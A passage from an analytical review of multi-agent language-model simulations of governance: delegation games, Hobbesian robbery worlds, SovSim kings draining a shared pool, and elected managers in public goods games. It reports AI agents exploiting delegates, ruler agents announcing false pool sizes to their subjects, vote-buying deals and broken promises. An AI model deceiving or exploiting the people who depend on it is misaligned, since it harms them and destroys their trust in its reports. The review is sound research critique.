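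Both models exploited more often in groups above the theoretical limit than in groups of three to seven. Luna's rate was 28.0% in the larger groups and 20.8% in the smaller ones, and Sol's was 44.0% and 31.5%. Luna's overall rate is higher than both of its figures here because it includes groups of two, where both models exploited nearly every delegate available. The theory predicts less exploitation in pairs, since a centre loses most when its only delegate leaves. But a delegate in a pair is already worse off than it would be alone, so the centre may reasonably expect it to leave anyway and exploit it before it does.

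The agents had to explain each decision, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used a statistical method to sort the words of those explanations into four themes. In the 440 cases where only Sol exploited, Luna's explanations were mostly about the higher fees it would pay for years after delegates left. This theme made up an average of 67.3% of Luna's explanations and 3.3% of Sol's. Sol mostly wrote that members would leave but others would join or return, so the group would stay about the same size. That theme made up 64.5% of Sol's explanations and 15.0% of Luna's.

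Sol's argument is good if replacements arrive. The theoretical limit of seven assumes that a departed member's place stays empty for the rest of the game. If someone instead fills it after one epoch, the centre of a group of seven expects to lose only about 0.11 points from the departure, against a gain of 1.96 from exploitation. The centre would gain more than it lost by exploiting members in any group of three or more. For exit to deter the centre of a group of seven, the place would have to stay empty for about 200 rounds, twice as long as the simulations lasted. Even in a group of three, it would have to stay empty for about 14 rounds.

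Centres in the simulations could usually fill the places that departing agents left. New members could join at every transition, and former members could come back. Before each later choice of group, a hidden random draw gave a departed agent a 50% chance of being allowed to rejoin its old centre. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues included this because permanent bans would eventually have left the agents with nowhere to go, but it also meant that a centre lost less when an agent left. Some Luna centres also expected their groups to recover. The researchers warn that explanations written after a decision may not reveal what caused it, so the difference between the models could come from arithmetic, optimism or something the explanations don't show.

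### What the prompts asked for

The prompts, which Mukhopadhyay and colleagues print in full, support a more modest conclusion than that both models want power and the stronger one abuses it more.

In the delegation game, every agent is told first to maximise its expected total personal payoff over the whole interaction, and then that all the others are doing the same. An agent that exploits a delegate to raise its own payoff is therefore doing its assigned task. Such instructions can change behaviour a good deal. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested agents in a game where a group can avoid a shared loss by contributing enough, and found that telling them only their own payoff mattered reduced most contributions when there was no risk of loss. All ten simulations of the delegation game used the selfish instruction, so we don't know how the same centres would have behaved without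 it. Their behaviour could have several explanations, from following orders to a more general tendency to take control.

The instructions refer to exploitation only as an "alternative treatment" that a centre may begin for any of its delegates. The neutral name avoids hinting at how a good or bad ruler would behave. It could also make the act feel more like an administrative option, although the instructions state exactly how much each delegate loses. The prompt for this decision also tells the centre to calculate its gain from the treatment, so every centre was prompted to consider exploitation in every round in which it had a delegate left to exploit.

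The prompt also supplied the idea of replacement. It states that forced departures do not prevent other eligible agents from joining, and it instructs the centre to treat "replacement entrants" as an uncertain event. Luna received the same prompt, so its wording can't explain why Sol gave replacement more weight than Luna did.

Volunteering is even weaker evidence of a wish for power, because it risks little. If several agents volunteer, one wins at random, and the losers can still join a group or stay alone. A winner that attracts nobody pays the full fee, as it would alone, and gives up only the chance to join another group for one epoch. A winner with a single delegate pays half a point per round, which is less than a delegate pays even in a group of thirty, and it can gain more by exploiting. A selfish player should therefore nearly always volunteer. This report defines power-seeking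 as acting to gain control beyond what the assigned task needs, and here the task itself gave agents enough reason to volunteer.

Delegates also had little choice about leaving. The program removed every exploited delegate at the end of the epoch and prevented it from rejoining immediately, so only delegates that had not been exploited could choose whether to leave. The simulations therefore test whether rulers respond to an automatic penalty, not whether agents recognise a bad ruler and leave. The rule also directly caused some of the fragmentation, because a centre that exploited all 29 of its delegates would lose them all at once, breaking up the single large group even if no agent had chosen to do so.

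Finally, Sol never governed anyone. It made its choices in situations that Luna's agents had created, with a memory of what Luna had done. In a society of Sol agents, centres might exploit more often, and free agents might learn from this and stay alone. Replacements would then be scarce, and the argument Sol used most would be wrong. But the argument could also turn out to work every time.

The replay may also exaggerate the gap, because it can count one disagreement several times. Once a centre starts exploiting a delegate, it continues until the end of the epoch, so in a live game Sol could start exploiting each delegate only once per epoch. In the replay Sol's choice has no effect, so if Luna leaves the delegate alone, Sol meets the same delegate in the next round and can choose to exploit it again, which is counted as another case. Such repeat counting would fit the timing, since the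 two models began exploitation about equally often in the first round of an epoch, when it gains the most, and Sol pulled ahead mainly in rounds two to four.

### When leaving works as a check

Exit restrains a ruler only if members notice that something is wrong, can leave, and are hard to replace. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues guaranteed the first two conditions but let the third depend on what the agents did. The agents could not talk to one another, and each delegate saw only its own treatment. A newcomer might notice from the public list of group sizes that a centre had lost ten members, but no other agent could warn it. Adding a public record of each centre's conduct could make replacements harder to find without changing the right to leave.

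People seem to respond to some of the same conditions. In an experiment that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cite, Chilean fishers often formed one large coalition when monitoring was cheap, and more and smaller coalitions when there was no monitoring. The theory predicts this pattern because better detection raises the largest coalition size that exit can protect. *The evolution of leader–follower reciprocity*, which sets out a theory of human leadership, also predicts that leaders become more domineering when followers find it hard to leave, because leaders give something up to benefit followers and stop doing so when they can get away with it.

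A delegate that leaves one Luna centre has mostly other Luna centres to choose from. The simulations do not establish how similarly those centres behaved, but if they all reason about replacements in the same way, competition between them may do little for members. A group led by several different models might offer a more meaningful choice, although Sol's record suggests that the alternative would not always be better.

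Agents can also leave to escape rules that are good for the group. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents played a public goods game and chose in each round whether to belong to an institution whose members could punish one another. One agent running on o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, joined at first because it hoped to influence the group for the better. After being punished, it argued for staying out, and by the sixth round it was a committed free-rider. If fishers can leave a lake with quotas for one without them, a fair warden may lose followers as quickly as a greedy one.

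### A society with no way out

An older experiment shows what can happen when followers can't leave. *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested an argument of the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who held that people without a government live in a war of all against all and escape it by submitting to a single sovereign in exchange for protection.

The simulation had nine agents running on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now several generations out of date. Each began with 2 units of food and 10 of land and ate 1 unit of food per day. Once a day an agent could farm, trade, give something away or rob another agent. The victim could fight back or concede, and if it conceded, the robber became its superior.

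In each of the four baseline runs, all the agents ended up under a single ruler. This happened on day 21 in the run that the paper follows day by day. Across 85 runs with various settings, robberies fell from 39.1% to 3.7% of all actions once the agents had a single ruler, while farming rose from 47.7% to 73.7% and trade from 13.2% to 22.8%.

The rules made a single ruler very likely. Concessions were permanent, and a subordinate could not submit to anyone else. If its superior later conceded to a third agent, the whole group passed to the new superior. There were nine independent leaders at the start, and each concession reduced that number by one, so eight concessions would leave a single ruler. Whether and when this happened depended on how often the agents conceded.

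An agent could win a fight without being much stronger than its opponent. The chance of winning depended on the difference in strength, and most differences were small. An agent with a fairly large advantage of 0.3 won about 57% of the time.

The prompts pushed the agents in the same direction. Dai and colleagues told each agent that it was self-centred and unrestrained by ethical considerations, and suggested that it could get food by robbing in the early days. An agent under attack was instructed to resist until it had lost many times to the same robber, and then concede. This probably explains one of the clearer findings, that agents with short memories took longer to submit, because an agent can't count defeats it doesn't remember. Even the general description of the world mentioned superiors who would punish cheats.

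The peace that followed was also partly a result of how violence was defined. Subordinates could not attack their superior or resist when the superior took their food or land. The paper counts resisted robberies as violence, and these fell from 31.2% of actions to 1.0%, partly because a superior's robberies of subordinates could not be resisted and so were not counted. The superior could take any amount. *Artificial Leviathan* does not separately measure the use of this power, but *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) examines it in a shared-resource game. The program had no action for setting up a milder arrangement, such as a ruler the agents could dismiss or a pact among equals, so the agents did not choose this one over those.

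*AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), a survey of the field, nevertheless presents the experiment as a sign that agents can establish institutions spontaneously. Dai and colleagues are more careful in places, writing that the pattern can arise from the drives and constraints they put into the prompts and denying that the agents want things as people do. But they still take the resemblance to Hobbes as a reason to think such simulations can model human society.

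### What later experiments change

In *MASS* (2026), agents spent about 23% of their resources on conflict when they had no state, and less than 10% after leaders and some form of government emerged. *MASS* treats this drop as support for theories that conflict gives rise to states.

A simulated sovereign is weak evidence about real ones if agents can respond to an institution in the opposite way from people. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared agent societies with the records of classic experiments on people. First-round contributions to a public good matched the human ones for eight of eleven models, but human contributions usually decline as a game goes on, and the agents' did not. When members could pay to punish one another, which raises contributions among people, contributions fell in four of the nine models that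 allowed the comparison.

The claim that agents in conflict gravitate towards one ruler has changed the most since 2024. In the delegation game, members could leave and newcomers could start rival groups. Half of the simulations began with one ruler over everyone, as *Artificial Leviathan* had ended, but none of those rulers kept everyone. The two experiments differ in their models, their prompts and almost every rule, so comparing them can't prove that the freedom to leave caused the different outcomes. A proper test would run the same game twice, once with permanent submission and once with free departure. Still, the rules on leaving are enough to explain both outcomes without assuming that agents prefer one ruler or many.

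Agents working on ordinary tasks have shown little sign of drifting towards a sovereign. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), groups that organised themselves stayed fairly flat, with no more than two layers of management even among 64 agents. The agents invented new roles for each task instead of settling into fixed positions. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) found something similar in that year's security incidents, where some agents came to direct others without a stable rank or any way to enforce commands. Their followers could stop following at any time and sometimes did, overwriting one another's work.

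## What a ruling agent takes when nothing limits it

In SovSim (Sovereignty over the Commons Simulation), subjects cannot leave their ruler, whereas delegates in the delegation game could leave a bad centre. Subjects also cannot talk to one another, vote or punish anyone. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) uses the simulation to measure how much the ruler takes from a shared stock when it moves last and, in the harsher versions, is allowed to take everything.

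### Four games with one pool

SovSim works much like GovSim's lake, but with dollars instead of fish. Four agents, usually running on the same model, share a pool worth $120 for twelve months. Each month they take money out in steps of $3, and whatever remains doubles, up to $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses permanently. There are four versions:

- In the game of equals, four citizens choose at the same time, and each can take up to $30.
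- In the boss game, three workers choose first. The boss sees what they took and then takes up to $30.
- In the king game, three peasants choose first, each still limited to $30. The king can then take any amount, including everything that remains.
- In the misreporting game, the peasants no longer see the size of the pool. The king announces a figure before they choose, and the figure may be false.

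An agent that takes z dollars in a month earns z/3 + R/4, where R is the number of dollars left after everyone has taken. Taking one more dollar earns the agent about 33 cents and loses it 25, a net gain of about 8 cents, while each of the other three agents loses 25 cents.

Suppose the three peasants take $15 each from a full pool, which leaves $75 for the king to choose from.

| King takes | Left in the pool | King's income | Each peasant's income | Next month's pool |
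|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $60 | $20.00 | $20.00 | $120 |
| $66 | $9 | $24.25 | $7.25 | Collapsed |
| $75 | $0 | $25.00 | $5.00 | Collapsed |

If the king takes $66 instead of $15, it gains $4.25 now but loses $20 a month for the remaining eleven months, or $220. Taking a smaller amount above $15 also loses money, because each extra dollar earns the king 8 cents but shrinks the next month's pool by $2, which costs the king at least 50 cents.

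A completely selfish king that plans ahead would therefore leave $60 in the pool for eleven months and take everything in the twelfth. So a pool that survives until the last month is weak evidence that the king is generous, and an early collapse suggests a cause other than well-planned greed.

### What people did with the same powers

SovSim adapts a laboratory experiment from *Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011), which had 280 participants in 70 groups of four. The payoffs were the same as in SovSim, but each group played only once, so nobody had a future pool to protect. Among groups sharing a common pool, those with a boss earned about as much as groups of equals. Groups with a king earned significantly less.

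The peasants took about $16.60 each, which left roughly $70 that the king could take. The average human king took about $48, or around two-thirds of it.

These amounts differ from those in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, which gives the human average as $18.16 and concludes that its greediest kings took three to four times as much as people. Cox and colleagues do report that kings "take" $18.16, but their graph plots $30 minus the amount taken, so the $18.16 is what kings took on top of a $30 share. The human average is therefore $48.16. In the first month, Llama-3.3-70B kings took $60 on average and GPT-4o-mini kings $72.60, about 1.2 and 1.5 times the human average. Kings running on the other four models in the comparison took between $12.60 and $28.80, less than people did.

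Human kings also took less when the pool came from peasants' contributions. Cox and colleagues ran a second version in which players started with their own money and could contribute it to a group fund that tripled in value. The possible payoffs were identical and the peasants behaved much the same, but kings took only 63 cents of the contributions on average. Cox and colleagues favour reciprocity as the explanation, because peasants who contribute have given the king something, while peasants who draw on a common pool have taken something, even if only a little. SovSim uses only the common-pool version, where human kings were harsher.

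### How long the pool lasted

SovSim ran each game five times with each of eleven models, all now at least a generation old. The table gives the average number of months the pool lasted, out of a maximum of twelve.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | Misreporting king |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 | 12 | 8.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 12 | 12 | 12 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12 | 12 | 11.4 | 11.6 |
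| o3 | 12 | 8.4 | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| GPT-5 | 12 | 12 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12 | 7.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Grok-4.1 Fast | 12 | 6.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| o4-mini | 8.8 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 12 | 12 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 12 | 12 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Ten of the eleven models never lost the pool when all agents had the same powers, so most models could evidently share it as equals. GPT-5 groups preserved the pool in all five runs as equals and all five with a boss, but in none with a king. GPT-4o groups survived every run with a king, but only three of five when the king could misreport.

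The kings differed widely in how much they took. Averaged over the months played, Gemini's kings took 15% of what the peasants had left, GPT-4o's took 30% and GPT-4o-mini's took 96%. Mistral's and Gemma's took everything in the first month. Across the six models the paper analyses most closely, a larger ruler's share tended to go with a shorter survival time (correlation −0.93). Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because taking more empties the pool sooner, and six models is a small sample.

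The five runs per game also provide less evidence than their number suggests. The main experiments set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero, so a model given the same prompt tends to give the same answer. Gemini's five king runs all ended with the same group earnings to the dollar, as did Mistral's five and Gemma's five, so each set is closer to one repeated run than to five separate trials.

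The researchers repeated two of the games at higher temperatures with two models. GPT-4o-mini's pool still collapsed in every run with a king, and its kings still took 87% to 94% of what remained. GPT-4o's kings kept the pool from collapsing in all runs at a temperature of 0.3 and in four of five at 0.6 and 0.9. Groups of equals survived in every run. The added randomness made GPT-4o's kings somewhat less reliable, but GPT-4o was still the only one of the two models whose pool usually survived under a king.

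### What removing the cap changed

A boss and a king both move last, knowing what the others took, but only the boss has a $30 cap, so comparing them shows the cap's effect. In 30 matched pairs of runs across six models, the pool lasted longer under the boss in 22 pairs, equally long in 7 and less long in 1. It lasted an average of 8.2 months under the boss and 4.5 months under the king.

The cap clearly held back greedy rulers for some models, since it stops a GPT-4o-mini boss from taking $72. It made the biggest difference for GPT-5, but GPT-5 behaved more strangely.

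GPT-5's bosses took about $30, the maximum, every month. The pool survived because the workers cut back to about $9 each, which kept the total at $57 and left just enough for the pool to refill. GPT-5's kings took less than the bosses at first, about $26 in the first month, but their peasants took about $15.60 each. That brought the total to roughly $73, and the pool started to shrink. So GPT-5's perfect record as a boss isn't evidence of restraint, and its failure as a king began partly because the peasants took so much.

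In their written reasoning, several GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini peasants argued that the king would probably take whatever they left, so they had better take the maximum first. This may explain why the peasants didn't cut back. A worker knows the worst the boss can do and can leave room for it, but a peasant has no such assurance. In o4-mini's groups, peasants took an average of $27 each in the first month, leaving the king $39. Even if the king had then taken nothing, the pool would have shrunk to $78.

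SovSim's king needs its subjects to show restraint but cannot guarantee that they will benefit from it. England's kings had the same problem with their lenders before 1688. The simulated kings lost a lot of income as a result. GPT-5's groups earned about $942 in total under a boss and $186 under a king, so a boss that received only a quarter of its group's earnings would have earned more than a king that kept everything.

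*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* compares the cap to the graduated sanctions that Ostrom found in well-run commons, where penalties grow with the offence. The comparison is misleading because the cap is what Ghoroghi calls regimentation. It makes it impossible for a boss to take more than $30, so there is never an offence to punish.

### Kings who misreport the pool

When kings could announce a false figure, they nearly always did. Across the six main models, the announcement was false in 108 of 115 months. GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama kings never gave the true figure. Most understated the pool, which can lead peasants to take less.

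In its prompt, the king was told that its figure did not need to match the true value and that the peasants would base their decisions on it. It was then asked to explain its "strategy" for the announcement. An agent given these instructions may reasonably treat a false announcement as the expected move. The peasants also knew that the king might lie, and their instructions valued the commons at $120, so they could estimate the true value well, at least in the first month. One GPT-4o-mini king announced $150, which is more than the pool can hold.

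False reports mainly changed who got the money. For the six models together, the pool lasted 0.7 months less than under an ordinary king, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The king's average share of what remained rose from 56% to 65%, and incomes became less equal.

Kings that misreport the pool do not always take heavily from it, though. o3's kings misreported in 91% of months but took only about a fifth of what remained. One announced $80 when the pool held $120, then took nothing, explaining that preserving the pool would earn more over the remaining eleven months. Counting lies alone would not distinguish this king from GPT-5's kings, whose pools never reached the twelfth month.

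### Poor planning

Many kings seem to have planned badly. A GPT-4o-mini king with $78 available correctly calculated its income for the month at several amounts, then took $72 and described the remaining $6 as reasonable for regrowth. Taking that much earned it $4.50 more than leaving $60 would have, but it destroyed the pool.

Yet GPT-4o-mini answered all 50 test questions about sustainable taking correctly, and all six models scored at least 92% on questions that offered a choice between a quick gain and a larger long-term one. They could recognise the better plan when a question pointed to it, but did not always use it while ruling. Moving last may have contributed, because a king sees what the others take and can calculate exactly how much to take to gain the most that month, while agents of equal rank have to guess each other's choices.

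The prompts may have encouraged short-term thinking too. They included a formula for "your payoff this month" but none for the whole year. They also included the rule that whatever remained would double, but omitted the rule that the pool collapses below $12. The king that left $6 could have expected $12 the next month, so its choice was less reckless than it appears, although giving up a pool of $120 for one of $12 was still a poor trade under the rules it had read.

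Agents can exhaust a shared resource even when none of them rules the others. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which four agents with equal powers drew electricity from a self-renewing reserve. Each had instructions to maintain its own supply, and none could communicate. Groups running on GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the reserve while demand stayed within what it could replace. When demand exceeded that level, groups on all three models overdrew the reserve, which later reduced their own supply.

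Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even self-interested users would have sustained the reserve if they valued each round at 95% of the one before. The agents behaved as if they cared much less about the future. An equally impatient king would do more damage because it can take more at once.

### Greed and the last month

GPT-4o's kings planned well, so poor planning cannot explain how much they took. They typically took $15 to $20 a month for eleven months, then about $75 in the twelfth. In their final-month explanations, they said they took more because there would be no future regrowth.

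*Theory of Scene* (2026), which tests a method for helping agents coordinate, notes that a selfish player in GovSim does best by exhausting the resource at the end if the end date is fixed and known. In the paper's 120-round games, agents took almost exactly the sustainable half of the resource each round until they harvested nearly everything at once.

The last month is therefore the best test of greed, because a king can no longer gain later by holding back. If peasants have left $75, a king that takes all of it instead of $15 gains $5 and costs each peasant $15. GPT-4o's kings made roughly that trade. Human kings took less on average in their last month. But GPT-4o's peasants also switched to maximising their own income in the final month, so the change was not limited to rulers.

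The prompts gave agents an income formula but, unlike those in the delegation game, did not tell them to be selfish. Many agents treated maximising income as the goal, and it is hard to say whether this was greed or a sensible guess about the task. Either way, GPT-4o's eleven months of restraint look more like prudence than a willingness to accept limits for its subjects' sake.

Gemini's kings seem more likely to have been generous. Their peasants took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount every month, and the kings made up for it by taking less in all but one month. But this could also be prudence, since a king that wants the pool to last has to take less when its peasants take too much. When Gemini's kings could misreport, the pool lasted only three months.

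### Playing the part of a king

Kings in stories are often greedy, and a model trained on those stories might imitate them. SovSim tested this by rerunning the king game with "king" and "peasant" replaced by "Agent D" and "Agent A". As ruler, GPT-4o-mini still emptied the pool almost immediately, taking 98% of what remained. GPT-4o still kept the pool from running out for all twelve months and took 30%, the same as before.

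So the word "king" did not cause either result. However, the test covers only the two extremes, since GPT-4o-mini could hardly have taken more and GPT-4o's pool could not have lasted longer. GPT-5 would have been more interesting to test because its groups always survived under a boss and never under a king.

Titles matter in at least some other settings. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that a more capable model deferred less to its partner when told it had senior status, even if the partner might have had useful information. The renamed ruler in SovSim also still knew that it could take everything, which may have suggested a role even without a title.

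Different explanations probably fit different models. Short-term calculation accounts well for GPT-4o-mini's behavior, and far-sighted self-interest for GPT-4o's. Fear of the king accounts for much of the collapse in GPT-5's and o4-mini's groups. None of these explanations requires a wish for power, and a king that empties the pool gains money for one month but no further control over anyone.

### Rulers who could not make a rule

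SovSim's rulers had only first-level authority, and little of it. A king could choose how much to take and, in one game, what to announce. It could not create or abolish institutions, set a quota, appoint a judge, or hold or cancel an election, and its subjects could not remove it. As with the warden that could only set quotas, the absence of elections is therefore not evidence about the kings.

SovSim also had no action that let a king adopt a binding cap on what it took, which was the most obvious remedy. A king whose peasants expect it to take everything would profit from a binding $30 cap, as the earnings of GPT-5's groups show. A GPT-4o king came closest when it took nothing in the first month, explaining that it wanted to signal its commitment to sustainability. The peasants in that run had taken a moderate $12 each, but nothing obliged the king to show the same restraint the next month.

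## Whether elected agents can be voted out

The peasants in SovSim could not remove a greedy king. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes the Hierarchical Game, in which five agents elect one of themselves as manager and vote again every five rounds.

The program gives the manager's role to whoever wins, and the manager cannot change the voting rules. The results can therefore show how agents vote, but not whether an elected agent would give up office if it could refuse.

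### What the manager can do

The agents play a public goods game with a manager added. Each round, every agent receives 20 tokens and privately decides how many to put in a pool. The program multiplies the pool by 1.6 and splits it equally among all five.

If all five agents contribute their 20 tokens, the pool of 100 becomes 160 and each agent ends the round with 32. If one agent keeps its tokens, the other four put in 80, which becomes 128 and is split five ways. The four contributors each end with 25.6 tokens, and the free-rider ends with 45.6. If nobody contributes, each agent stays at 20. An agent gets back only 0.32 of each token it contributes, so keeping all 20 leaves it 13.6 tokens better off than contributing them, whatever the others do.

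The manager plays too, but it sees each agent's contribution, while the workers see only the total. Each round it can spend up to 10 tokens on punishment and 10 on rewards. Each token it spends takes three from the target or gives the target three. Spending 5 tokens on punishment takes 15 from a free-rider, slightly more than it gained by free-riding, so the manager can deter two free-riders at once. Even a selfish manager has some reason to punish, because it spends 5 tokens and gets back 6.4 in every later round in which the free-rider contributes in full.

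Nobody can punish the manager. It could keep its own 20 tokens each round, and the workers would see only that the total was 20 short.

Before a vote, the incumbent defends its record, and all the candidates give speeches and can send private messages to individual voters. Each agent has one vote, which the incumbent may cast for itself. The candidate with the most votes wins, so an incumbent can win with two votes out of five, its own and one worker's, if the other three workers each vote for a different challenger.

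### Seventy-five elections and four defeats

In June 2026, Seyedin and colleagues queried six models released in 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus. Groups whose agents all ran on one model never replaced their manager in 27 elections. Mixed groups, each with five of the six models, replaced their manager in 4 of 48 elections (8.3%).

The incumbents clearly had an advantage, because agents voting at random would have kept the manager only about one time in five. The difference between the two kinds of group is much less certain. If the four defeats had been distributed at random among the 75 elections, all four would have occurred in mixed groups about 16% of the time. The elections are also not independent. A twenty-round game has at most four, so the 27 elections in groups that were not mixed could come from as few as seven games.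 These results only weakly support Seyedin and colleagues' conclusion that diversity "appears to be a governance requirement".

The incumbent managers may have won without broad support because the other votes were split among several challengers. If so, a different voting rule might have removed some managers.

An election in the AI Village shows how much the voting rule can matter. In this project, agents running on different companies' models work together on shared goals. According to AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week's goal!*, the agents first voted by approving as many candidates as they liked, and three candidates tied with nine approvals each. DeepSeek-V3.2 then won the runoff by seven votes to one, with none for the third candidate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote this summary of the election, which may contain errors. Seyedin and colleagues did not try a runoff.

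### Entrenchment or satisfied voters

A long run of victories, like that of Mexico's ruling party, does not by itself show whether voters were content or had no real choice. In the Hierarchical Game, there is a good case that voters were content. Agents in the mixed groups contributed something in 99% to 100% of cases, and the average contribution ranged from 14.85 to 19.85 tokens across the mixes. Even in the mix that contributed least, full contributions would have raised each agent's income only from about 28.9 to 32 tokens per round, before rewards and punishments, so a voter had more to lose than to gain by electing someone new.

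When all the agents in a group run on the same model, voters have little reason to expect a challenger to manage differently from the incumbent, although the two have different memories and their answers vary randomly.

In the four defeats, the voters may have been moving between two good options. The role passed back and forth between Claude and Grok. Seyedin and colleagues call this "power oscillation" and contrast it with a search for better leaders, but they also rank Claude and Grok first and second as managers.

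The Qwen groups come closest to having a bad incumbent. With a manager, their agents contributed in only 56% to 76% of cases and earned less than any other group, yet they never replaced the manager. Replacing it probably would not have helped, judging by other games Seyedin and colleagues ran, in which the manager was either permanent or changed every round.

| Model | Permanent manager | Elected manager | Rotating manager |
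|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 340 | 334 | 340 |
| Grok | 330 | 310 | 309 |
| Gemini | 323 | 328 | 326 |
| DeepSeek | 310 | 296 | 305 |
| GPT-4o | 279 | 270 | 305 |
| Qwen | 227 | 230 | 209 |

The scores are average tokens per agent above a starting balance. It is unclear how they follow from the payoff formula, so only the comparisons are very useful. Qwen groups did worse when the manager kept changing. GPT-4o groups did 35 tokens better, so their voters are more likely than Qwen's to have lost out by keeping the same manager. For the other four models, the way of choosing a manager made little difference.

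Testing whether voters keep a manager because it is entrenched or because they are satisfied would require a manager that does badly, a better candidate, and voters who can see the difference. Seyedin and colleagues already had such managers in another experiment, where four Claude workers contributed an average of 19.88 tokens under a Grok manager and 10.00 under a Qwen manager. But the manager was permanent, and each pairing played only two games. Repeating those games with elections would test the question directly. The vote would be working as a check if the Claude workers removed Qwen and kept Grok, but not if they kept both. Limiting the vote to two candidates would rule out a split opposition as the reason a manager stayed in office.

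Some voters may also care more about who the manager is than about how it performs, so a manager with a loyal bloc might survive a poor record. Revealing each agent's model made no difference in the Hierarchical Game. But in a leader-election game in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents labelled with their model families formed blocs, and one agent switched its vote to present "a unified Gpt front".

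Frequent turnover doesn't prove that elections work, because the same majority can keep power while the office changes hands. In *LLM Economist* (2025), agents running on a small Llama 3 model elected one of themselves each year to set everyone's taxes. With 100 agents, the office changed hands almost every year, and the group's welfare rose or fell with the quality of the winner's policy. With three agents, two of them kept electing each other and left the third about 25% worse off.

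### How far to trust the numbers

Seyedin and colleagues planned five games for each combination of model and rules, but the actual number was two to five, according to an appendix. They report averages without any measure of how much the games varied, and warn against reading much into differences of a few percentage points.

Even large differences may be unreliable. Two of their experiments include the same condition, in which agents in same-model groups had no manager and could not talk to each other. Gemini's agents contributed in 96% of cases in one experiment and 55.5% in the other. For DeepSeek, the figures were 64% and 97%.

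Giving a manager the power to punish probably did little to make Grok more cooperative, at least as measured by the number of agents contributing. Cooperation rose from 16% without a manager to 100% with one, but in that comparison only the agents with a manager could talk to one another. When Seyedin and colleagues allowed conversation without a manager, cooperation reached 95%.

### Paying the manager

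In the standard game, the manager earns nothing extra for holding office. In one variation, it receives a salary of 5 extra tokens per round, or 25 over a five-round term. The table shows how many private messages per 100 agent-rounds Seyedin and colleagues classified as offers of a deal. An agent-round is one agent playing one round, so a full game of five agents and twenty rounds has 100.

| Model | Offers without a salary | Offers with a salary |
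|---|---|---|
| Claude | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

The salary led three models that had made no offers before to start offering deals. Qwen's rate of deal-making more than doubled, and Claude's rose slightly. Grok's increase was tiny, amounting to seven messages if all five planned games took place. Deal-making fell when the manager had to pay 3 tokens per round to hold the role.

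The agents were instructed to maximise their own total earnings, so the task required them to compete harder for a paid job. Votes are also cheap to buy, since a manager can spend 5 tokens to give a supporter 15 and still keep 20 tokens of its salary. The prompt also mentions that candidates may send "private deal messages". Both versions of the game had this line, so it cannot explain the effect of the salary, but it may explain why agents thought of private deals.

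The "deal" label also covers some fairly ordinary campaigning. In one example from Seyedin and colleagues, a Claude agent promises to reward agents that cooperate and asks whether it can count on the recipient's vote. Politicians often make this kind of promise in public. Nobody has checked the classification against human judgement.

Of the vote-buying deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace from vote to reward, both sides honored only 18%. The voter broke 39% and the manager broke 33%. Bought votes are unlikely to explain why incumbents almost never lost in the Hierarchical Game. Agents in Emergence World also made vote-buying offers.

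### Anonymous punishment

Normally, all the agents see whom the manager punished, by how much and why. In the anonymous version, a punished agent sees only that it has lost tokens, and the others see nothing. That agent can still guess who was responsible, since only the manager can punish, but the manager no longer has to justify the punishment.

Seyedin and colleagues measured honesty by comparing what agents publicly promised to contribute with what they gave. They counted a promise as broken if the gap was more than 5 tokens or 25% of the promised amount.

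| Model | Broken promises, public punishment | Broken promises, anonymous punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Grok | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini | 4.2% | 7.3% |
| Qwen | 21.4% | 21.7% |

Four models became somewhat less honest, while DeepSeek stayed honest and Qwen stayed dishonest. These changes are small enough that a few more games could alter them. The description of the experiment lists only Claude, GPT-4o, Grok and Qwen, so it is unclear where the figures for the other two models came from.

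When punishments are secret, voters have little to judge a manager by, and the manager could punish its critics without anyone else finding out. Seyedin and colleagues do not report whether secrecy changed how managers behaved or how likely voters were to remove them.

### Elected leaders on the lake

Elections might still help a group choose a good leader in the first place. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* by adding a monthly election to GovSim's fishing lake. In the main version, eight agents fish for up to six months, and the remaining fish multiply by a random factor between 1 and 3 instead of always doubling.

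Faulkner and colleagues compared groups with elections, groups under a permanent leader and groups without a leader in 640 simulations run on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In groups with elections, four agents are candidates and the other four vote. Each candidate's prompt gives it one of four attitudes towards others. An altruistic candidate sacrifices its own income to help them, a prosocial one wants everyone to do well, an individualistic one cares only about its own income, and a competitive one also wants to beat everyone else. The candidates write agendas, the voters choose one, and every agent sees the winner's agenda before fishing.

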